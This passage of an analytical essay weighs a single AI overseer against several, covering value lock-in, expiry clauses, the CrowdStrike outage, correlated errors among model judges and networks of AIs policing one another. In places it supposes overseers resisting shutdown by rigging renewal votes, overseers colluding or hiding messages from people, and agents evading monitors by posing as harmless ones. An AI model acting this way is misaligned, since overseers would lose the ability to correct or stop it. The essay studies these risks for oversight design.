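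Finally, people inside a state may rebel. A coup usually requires soldiers or police to take part, or at least to stand aside. If loyal AI replaced them, nobody could stage one. A popular uprising could still happen, but it would fail if the AI forces were strong enough.

### How sure Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that AI would keep pursuing the same goals, because they can't rule out every way goals might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by allowing no progress. Over billions or trillions of years, the institution might meet a powerful alien civilisation. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments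 justify at least a 20 per cent chance that this is possible.

All these figures are about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want one that its founders could never change. Their central claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

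But they do not think lock-in has to begin with such a decision. An institution could at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to improve its technology so that it could last for centuries. There might be no single day on which its values locked in. This seems the more likely route for an overseer, since governments are more willing to sign a 20-year treaty than a permanent one.

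### Caplan's world without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government could make tyranny permanent, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He asked why totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, had lasted such a short time. He concluded that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to go on as before, not because the systems worked badly. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his modest reforms. The systems had been most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

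Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn nothing from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that they could remove it at little risk. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because there would be no other country to overtake it.

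Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork, and he wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. Ilya Somin, who shares Caplan's general view, guessed in a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

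Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. He doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because others would soon have the technology too. But an overseer set up to stop others from acquiring dangerous AI would be designed to keep them from catching up.

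An AI overseer would not have to be totalitarian, and countries under it could remain as different as Norway and North Korea. Their citizens could still compare schools, taxes and police, but not life with and without the overseer, because every country would have it. If the overseer prevented ten useful inventions for every dangerous one, its officials might never find out. Caplan's argument therefore also applies to a narrow overseer, though only to the part of life it controls.

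### Decay

Robin Hanson doubts that an institution without competitors could keep working well. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he lists systems that decay with age. Programmers add features to large software systems until the parts depend on each other so much that changes become too expensive and someone has to start from scratch. Laws grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But industries with many competing firms keep improving even as individual firms decline. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like a single firm or an industry. If it resembled a firm, it would have no competitor to replace it when it decayed.

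Hanson makes a similar case against AI lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Software can already last indefinitely, he notes, but it rots and people keep changing what it does. Nations and cities can outlast everyone in them, yet their values change a great deal. He concludes that an AI could be immortal without having stable values or controlling the world.

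A defender of the lock-in argument could reply that software rots mainly because people keep adapting it to new conditions. An overseer could regularly restore its original version, and it would need fewer changes if it also prevented the world from changing. Hanson himself asks whether a very simple, modular system would be safe from rot. But an overseer that has to recognise new kinds of dangerous agent can't remain simple or unchanged unless it stops people from creating such agents.

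Decay might also leave the overseer incompetent but still in charge. A declining company goes bankrupt because customers prefer its rivals, but a universal overseer would have none. It might miss a growing number of dangerous agents each year while still being able to pause the agents of a hospital or newspaper. Its benefits would then disappear long before it did. Hanson has since conceded in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying scenario, a world government that works well but has bad values.

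### Mistaken goals and surviving outsiders

The founders will probably get some of the overseer's goals wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have noticed. Someone might hope that people would eventually see such mistakes, refuse to put up with them, and bring the system down.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, an institution could preserve even incoherent values by preventing the reflection that would expose them as incoherent. A mistake ends an overseer only if it harms the overseer itself or angers someone strong enough to act, so the mistakes that last longest are likely to be ones that hurt other people. For example, an overseer that wrongly classifies its own maintenance agents as dangerous and pauses them will soon break down, but one that makes the same mistake about a minority's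 news service can carry on for centuries.

The possibility of outsiders is a stronger objection, because the argument assumes a dominant institution, and a universal overseer may never become dominant. A state with its own chips and agents could defeat the overseer or show people that life without it was better. Outsiders who begin with 1 per cent of the world's resources but grow faster than everyone else can catch up within decades, according to an earlier calculation.

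Most agents outside an overseer would not stop it from becoming permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to control only military power and unauthorised space travel, and possibly the spread of some ideas, so a million people running harmless agents at home would not endanger it. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since one successful attack might spread through an entire centralised system. The institution might also have to ban any AI better than its own. An overseer that left out even one great power would not meet any of these conditions for long, so lock-in is much less likely under partial exit than under complete coverage.

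### Whether one ban could be permanent by itself

Lock-in can also be good. Almost everyone would welcome a permanent guarantee that nobody will release a pathogen able to kill billions. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, it is best to lock in open-minded values, but that it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. He also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

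A permanent ban on one act seems much less dangerous than a permanent set of values. Under a ban on releasing deadly pathogens, people could still argue and change their minds about religion, taxes and art. But a ban has to be enforced, and permanent enforcement has other consequences.

Somebody must decide what the ban covers. A vaccine laboratory may need to handle the same viruses a terrorist would use, and in 200 years the most dangerous organisms may be of a kind nobody has yet imagined. The enforcer would have to judge how much risk to accept for the sake of medical progress. Finnveden and colleagues note that the enforcer need not settle every borderline case as its founders would have, as long as it stops all flagrant violations and rarely interferes with normal life. Meeting that standard would require fairly little judgement.

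The enforcer must also remain stronger than anyone who might want to break the ban. If a country could build an army of agents able to defeat the enforcer, the ban would last only as long as that country chose to obey it. A permanent ban on one weapon therefore also limits how strong anyone else may become, for as long as the weapon can be built. This limit has much wider effects than the ban, because it determines who can overrule the enforcer on any issue.

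A ban that a majority can repeal isn't locked in, but if nobody can repeal it, people are stuck with any mistake in its wording and with whoever enforces it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing an institution so that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes, can change it. A large majority could then replace the enforcer or rewrite its rules, but a small group could not. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that without competing states, and with the help of AI, the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time. The voting rules in that constitution might be harder to change than the ban.

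A ban can thus be permanent without fixing people's values as a whole, but it probably has to fix some facts about who holds power. The founders could fix less by controlling materials rather than people, where that works, and by letting members replace the enforcer while the ban remains in force. They could also settle for a ban that lasts only as long as it is needed. If clean air and fast vaccines eventually made every pathogen harmless, there would be no need for a permanent enforcer.

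### An overseer that expires after 20 years

An expiry date seems to avoid lock-in altogether. It is compatible in principle with Finnveden and colleagues' argument that an institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it or its values required it to stop. If an AI could preserve a goal for a million years, it could also preserve an instruction to shut down after 20 years.

Suppose that 60 states set up an AI overseer in 2030. It can pause any agent, and its authority lapses in 2050 unless two-thirds of the members vote to renew it. For it to end in 2050, all of the following must still be true:

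1. The expiry clause means what it meant in 2030. Nobody has added an extension for emergencies, and the clause also applies to any newer AI that the overseer has helped to build.
2. The overseer's AI accepts the clause and has acquired no aim that shutting down would thwart.
3. Members can vote freely, without fearing that the overseer will pause the agents their governments rely on.
4. More than a third of the members are willing to let it end, because they have another way to deal with dangerous agents or no longer need one.
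5. Somebody outside the overseer can cut it off if it refuses to stop.
6. Hospitals, banks and power grids can run without its permission.
7. No state, company or AI inherits its powers, as another AI would when Goertzel's Nanny handed over control.

If each of the seven conditions had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, there would be about a 48 per cent chance that all of them held. But the conditions are not independent. An overseer that wanted to survive could both interfere with the vote and disable the cut-off, so if the second condition failed, the third and fifth would probably fail too. If the AI and its directors were content to stop, several of the other conditions would be easier to meet.

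It also matters whether the clause requires a vote to renew the overseer or a vote to end it. Here, 21 of the 60 states can end the overseer by refusing to renew it. If the treaty instead required a two-thirds vote to end it, the same 21 states could keep it going against the wishes of the other 39.

An overseer with an expiry date could become permanent without anyone breaking a rule, because the chance of ending it may fall with each term. By 2050, a 40-year-old official will have spent her whole adult life under the overseer, and few engineers will remember how to run a power grid without it. Suppose there is a 48 per cent chance that the overseer ends after its first 20-year term. If that chance stayed the same every term, the overseer would have only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting beyond a century. If growing dependence halved the chance each term, to 24 per cent, then 12 per cent,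 the overseer would have about a 32 per cent chance of lasting beyond a century and about a 31 per cent chance of never ending.

Members may freely keep renewing an overseer that does its job well, but renewal is a failure if they vote for it because they have forgotten how to do without the overseer. Shorter terms would give them less time to forget and would avoid the weakness of long binding periods in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model. Members could also suspend the overseer in one region for a week each year, starting with the region's least dangerous agents. Engineers would learn which hospitals and power grids still needed its permission, and voters would have the comparison that Caplan thought a world government would take away. However, a dangerous agent might use that week to escape. If members judged that risk too high every year until 2050, they would probably not let the overseer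 expire then either.

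## How one overseer fails compared with several

Members who were afraid to suspend the overseer for a week would also have to plan for it stopping by accident. A universal overseer is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure would stop or corrupt the whole system. It could go offline, it could apply a wrong judgement to every agent at once, or an attacker could take it over. Several overseers might cover for one another, but only if they did not all fail together.

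### Outages, misjudgements and break-ins

Suppose agents need the overseer's permission before they move money or change software. If its servers lose power, no permissions arrive, and people notice within minutes.

Suppose an update makes the overseer mistake an ordinary way of compressing files for a sign that an agent is copying itself. It would pause agents in banks, airlines and clinics in every country. A human inspector with the same mistaken belief would probably disrupt one company before a colleague objected. If the update instead made the overseer miss real self-copying, nobody would see anything wrong until an agent escaped. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a flaw in one agent's design appears in every copy of it, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think independently. An overseer that ran as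 a million copies of one model would have the same weakness.

An attacker who stole the overseer's keys could misuse it much as a corrupt director could, without having to win the job. He could pause the agents that defend a rival's power grid, or add his own agents to the approved list. Since one successful break-in would give him power over every agent, it could be worth years of his effort.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

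On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting cyberattacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. They made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The update was a small file that described new patterns of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had never made real use of the twenty-first, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed. Windows crashed too, because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor everything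 else on the machine. The tool that checked such files before release also assumed there would be 21 values, so it passed the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But a machine that crashed whenever it started often couldn't download the correction, so somebody had to start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million machines would have taken more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that over 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

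The company had sent the file to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages. If it had first tried the file on 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. An overseer could introduce a new rule in the same way, but the other 99 per cent of agents would have to wait for protection against the threat that prompted it.

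In some ways, a universal overseer could fail worse than Falcon did. More than 99 per cent of Windows machines kept working in July 2024, and people used them to organise the repairs. If an overseer's failure stopped every agent, technicians might have no working agents to help them, and by then they might have forgotten how to work without them. The Falcon crash was also an accident that everyone could see, while an attacker would try to hide a fault. But an overseer would not have to run inside every machine as Falcon does. If it only sent out permissions, its failure would not damage the machines, and they could resume work as soon as it came back.

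### When the overseer goes silent

The designers must decide in advance what agents do when they lose contact with the overseer. A fail-closed system stops everything when this happens, and a fail-open system lets everything continue. The right choice depends on the system, since a bank vault should stay shut in a power cut but a fire exit should open.

When a single overseer fails, as in a deliberate shutdown, halting agents may stop hospitals and power grids, while letting them continue leaves the dangerous ones unsupervised. Suppose that halting every agent for a day would cost $30 billion and a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion. Halting is then cheaper only if a day without supervision carries more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Nobody could estimate that chance well, and it would depend on whether agents were set to halt or continue during an outage. Someone who knew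 they would continue could prepare a dangerous agent and then cause an outage, whereas if they were known to halt, an enemy state or a blackmailer could stop the world's agents just by jamming the overseer.

One compromise is to give each agent a permit that lasts for a limited time. If agents renew a 24-hour permit every hour, each has at least 23 hours left when the overseer stops responding, so a short outage stops none of them. The drawback is that a dangerous agent the overseer can no longer reach may also keep running for up to a day. Permits could therefore last longer for some kinds of work than for others. An agent that adjusts a patient's medication might have a week, and one that can order synthetic DNA only ten minutes. This would avoid most of the harm from halting agents, but somebody would have to classify them correctly, and a dangerous agent would try to get a longer permit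 by posing as a medical one.

### What redundancy buys

Having several overseers could make it very rare for all of them to be offline at once. An overseer that is offline 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If three such overseers fail independently, all three are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. But if all three rent servers from a company that is offline 0.1 per cent of the time, they are down together for almost nine hours a year.

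The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose each of three overseers misses 5 per cent of dangerous acts, and an act succeeds only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of this is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or about 0.01 per cent. Of a million dangerous acts, one overseer would miss 50,000 and the three together only 125.

Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses are acts that all three miss, perhaps because all three learned from the same examples. These acts make up 2.5 per cent of the total. The remaining misses rarely coincide and add only about 16 acts in a million. Together the three miss about 25,000 acts in a million, which is half as many as a single overseer but 200 times as many as three independent ones. Seven more overseers with the same blind spot would catch almost none of these acts.

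### How alike the mistakes of language models are

Overseers built from today's language models would probably share some of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

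| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but more accurate models also shared more, even when different companies had built them. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Three overseers bought from three companies may therefore not fail independently.

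Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

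which also takes account of how confident each model is in each answer. A score of zero means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. An overseer with this bias would be most lenient towards agents built from models like its own, which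 might well include copies of itself.

Studies from 2026 found similar patterns in newer models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. People disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the errors are debatable, but Kohli found that the difficulty of the pairs explained only a small part of the shortfall.

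To express such results as a number of independent judges, Kohli uses the formula

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. For Kohli's nine models, *ρ* was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6.

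*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of the two tests, however, the three leading models alone still voted more accurately than the larger mixture.

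None of these figures can replace the shared half in the example of three overseers. Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, "allow" or "block", two mistaken overseers would always give the same answer. The models in these tests were answering exam questions or comparing texts, and nobody was trying to fool them. An attacker would look for acts that all the overseers miss, so the shared part could be larger than in any of these tests. Designers could reduce the shared part by having overseers use different kinds of evidence. For example, a language model could read an agent's messages while a simple meter measures its electricity use.

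### What it takes to block an act

Several overseers need a rule for disagreements. Suppose again that each of three overseers misses 5 per cent of dangerous acts and also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. The table compares two rules, first when mistakes are independent and then when half of each overseer's mistakes are shared by all three.

| Rule | Missed dangers (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Missed dangers (half shared) | False alarms (half shared) |
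|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Any of three may block | 0.01% | 2.97% | 2.5% | 1.99% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 0.73% | 0.03% | 2.7% | 0.51% |

Because nearly all acts are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose agents perform a billion acts a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and three independent overseers each miss 5% of dangerous acts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If any one overseer can block an act, they miss about one dangerous act every eight days but stop almost 30 million harmless acts a day. If two must agree, they miss about seven dangerous acts a day and stop about 300,000 harmless ones. Letting any overseer block is sensible for acts that could kill millions, where a delay matters little by comparison, but requiring a majority is better for ordinary work.

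The choice of rule also determines how many overseers an attacker must take over. If any one overseer may block agents, an attacker who takes over one can halt harmless agents everywhere. If each of three overseers has an independent 2 per cent chance of falling to an attacker in a year, the chance that at least one falls is 5.9 per cent, almost three times the risk with a single overseer. Under majority rule, an attacker would need at least two, and the chance that two or more fall is 0.12 per cent.

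Under majority rule, the designers must also decide how to count an overseer that has gone silent. If its silence counts as a vote to allow, both of the others must agree to block, and they miss 9.75 per cent of dangerous acts. If its silence counts as a vote to block, either of the others can block alone, so they miss only 0.25 per cent, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent.

A vote among several overseers can also be less accurate than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the researchers found no way of telling which model to believe without knowing the answer. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of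 the time on average, so wrong answers often looked like a consensus.

No rule for combining overseers' judgments is best for every pattern of mistakes. Hossain and colleagues suggest that if most overseers share the same errors, agreement among those that tend to err together should count for less. If only a few share a weakness, counting how many of the others agree works better. They recommend choosing the rule by testing it on cases where the right answer is known. Simple majority did best in all eight sets of factual claims they tested, so the more elaborate rules may seldom be worth the trouble.

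A third arrangement lets each agent's operator pick one overseer, whose decision is final. Suppose a strict overseer misses 2 per cent of dangerous acts and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless ones, while a lenient one misses 20 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent. If a company's agents perform a million harmless acts a year, and the company loses $100 each time one is blocked, it would lose $3 million a year with the strict overseer and $100,000 with the lenient one. The company would choose the lenient one to save money, even if it meant no harm. A criminal would choose the same overseer because it misses more dangerous acts.

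Even if common minimum rules made three overseers equally strict, free choice among them would still be dangerous, because a criminal who knew their blind spots could pick one that would miss his plan. If their misses were independent, at least one of the three would miss 14.3 per cent of dangerous acts, almost three times the rate of a single overseer. Shared mistakes help here because they leave the criminal fewer blind spots to choose from. If half of each overseer's misses were shared, the figure would be 9.8 per cent.

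### Networks of AIs that police one another

Polycentric oversight is oversight by several formally independent centres of authority. In one version, the AIs themselves are those centres. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a network of advanced AIs that together are far more intelligent than any single one that goes wrong, and can therefore stop it. The AIs would also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide the whole future, whereas a mistake in a single superintelligence's goals might.

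Turchin and colleagues set three conditions for such a network. The AIs must all gain from cooperating, have a peaceful way to settle disputes, and want a common police force that detects any AI trying to improve itself without limit. To get there, developers could share ideas, data and results throughout their work, so that nobody gained a decisive lead. A developer who left to work in secret would lose access to the others' results, and the others might take its silence as a warning. In 1939, German scientists stopped publishing papers on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb.

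A network of AI overseers would resemble an immune system, which protects the body with many cells, none of which has to understand the whole disease. Each agent would watch others and be watched by them. When enough monitors reported the same agent, the network would slow it down, isolate it or shut it off. The monitors could be quite weak. Suppose 20 monitors watch each agent, and each notices 20 per cent of dangerous acts and raises a false alarm over 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the network acts whenever at least three raise an alarm, and their mistakes are independent, it catches 79 per cent of dangerous acts and stops only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

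The calculation fails if the monitors are copies of one model, since they may all miss the same act. An immune system also reacts after an infection has begun. That may be soon enough to stop a fraud, but Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous AI might quickly build a virus or a huge nuclear bomb in one place and kill everyone. A body's immune system protects that body, but somebody would have to decide whom the network protects and what behaviour it treats as a disease.

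### The three tiers of the August 2026 framework

Reid and colleagues describe less ambitious arrangements that companies could use now. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared their framework for the Australian government in August 2026. The framework sorts systems of interacting agents by how much governance the agents share.

An insurer might use agents to process claims. While they deal only with one another, they are under singular governance, because the insurer owns them all and can stop any of them. If they start trading on a marketplace shared with garages and hospitals, they enter federated governance, where each company controls its own agents and all accept the marketplace's rules. If the insurer then lets its agents deal with strangers on the internet, they are in an open environment with no central authority. They should distrust every stranger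 until they can verify what it is. Any common rules come from standards that people adopt voluntarily, which the framework calls polycentric governance.

As the insurer's agents work further outside the company, it can fix fewer problems alone. It can repair its own software, but only the marketplace can expel a dishonest garage's agent, and perhaps nobody can deal with a swarm of anonymous agents. Reid and colleagues list who could act against each risk, and for some risks they list nobody. A universal overseer would fill those gaps by in effect bringing the whole world under singular governance. But even when one company owns all the agents, an error in one may spread to others, or agents that each work correctly may together do something nobody intended.

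The framework offers organisations practical advice, not a plan for preventing catastrophe, and it assumes that at least one organisation in each interaction governs its agents. Companies told Reid and colleagues that they still rarely connect agents across different parts of the business on purpose, so most of the dangers in open environments are still hard to measure.

### Collusion, races and gaps between jurisdictions

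Overseers could come to cooperate against the people they serve without deliberately agreeing to. In experiments, pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages. Two AI overseers that regularly inspect each other might similarly learn that each has an easier time when neither reports the other. Overseers might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which Reid and colleagues list as a danger for agents in general. Rewarding an overseer for every proven fault it finds in another would make collusion less attractive, though it might encourage false accusations.

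The developers of a network could also race one another. Turchin and colleagues cite a model by Bostrom and others in which risk is lower when fewer teams compete and when teams don't know how far ahead anyone is. A network of AIs would need many teams and a lot of openness, so the features that keep any one AI from dominating could also make the teams more reckless. Overseers could race as well, since each must stay strong enough to restrain the others. Small overseers have an advantage here because their members can more credibly threaten to leave.

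A harmful plan can also go unnoticed when each overseer covers only one territory. Suppose a customer in Brazil rents an agent that runs on Irish servers and operates a laboratory robot in Singapore. The Brazilian overseer sees a rental, the Irish one sees encrypted calculations, and the one in Singapore sees an order for a legal chemical. A single overseer might see the whole plan. Several could too if they pooled their records, but the shared database would be another single point of failure, because an attacker who altered it could mislead them all. Each overseer could keep a full copy, which would protect the records from tampering but give spies more places to steal them.

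### The lone optimiser

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues criticise the idea of a single dominant AI on different grounds. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train it as though the world did not react to it. Developers usually train models on fixed data and test them on fixed questions, but people, companies and other AIs change their behaviour once a system is in use. In one of the paper's imagined examples, three restaurant-booking systems make false reservations to secure the best tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does its own job well, but the restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get in.

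An AI trained this way tends to undermine itself, because the harder it exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason others have to change the pattern. An overseer trained on the agents of 2026 might learn that stolen models usually run at night on rented chips. Once it acted on this, thieves would run them by day. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a cleverer AI could predict all such reactions, because its arrival would create situations that no past data describe, people would respond to its predictions, and it would have to model too many people and machines at once. Even if it could predict everything, they argue, its decisions would lack legitimacy in an open society unless the people affected could challenge them.

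The paper also considers the objection that systems of many actors fail worse. They can race to the bottom, collude or reach deadlock, and each additional actor is one more that can fail. The objection also holds that a single well-aligned AI would be easier to check than an ecosystem nobody understands. Trivedi and colleagues accept that many actors often fail to coordinate and that spreading power guarantees nothing by itself. But they think the objection compares a good single system with a bad group. A single AI would also have to act among people, institutions and other programs, and if its designers had ignored them, it would meet the same problems after release, when they are hardest to fix. Societies also have long experience governing many actors, for example through regulation. And if a single AI's alignment is slightly wrong, there is no backup and no rival to expose the mistake.

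This reply is convincing if the overseer's designers tested it only on old data. It is weaker if they tested it among agents that adapt and try to evade it, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend. They also cite the internet, immune systems and ecosystems as evidence that distributed systems are resilient. The internet can route messages around a broken cable, but it also carried CrowdStrike's faulty file to millions of machines in little over an hour, because machines in thousands of separate organisations all ran the same program.
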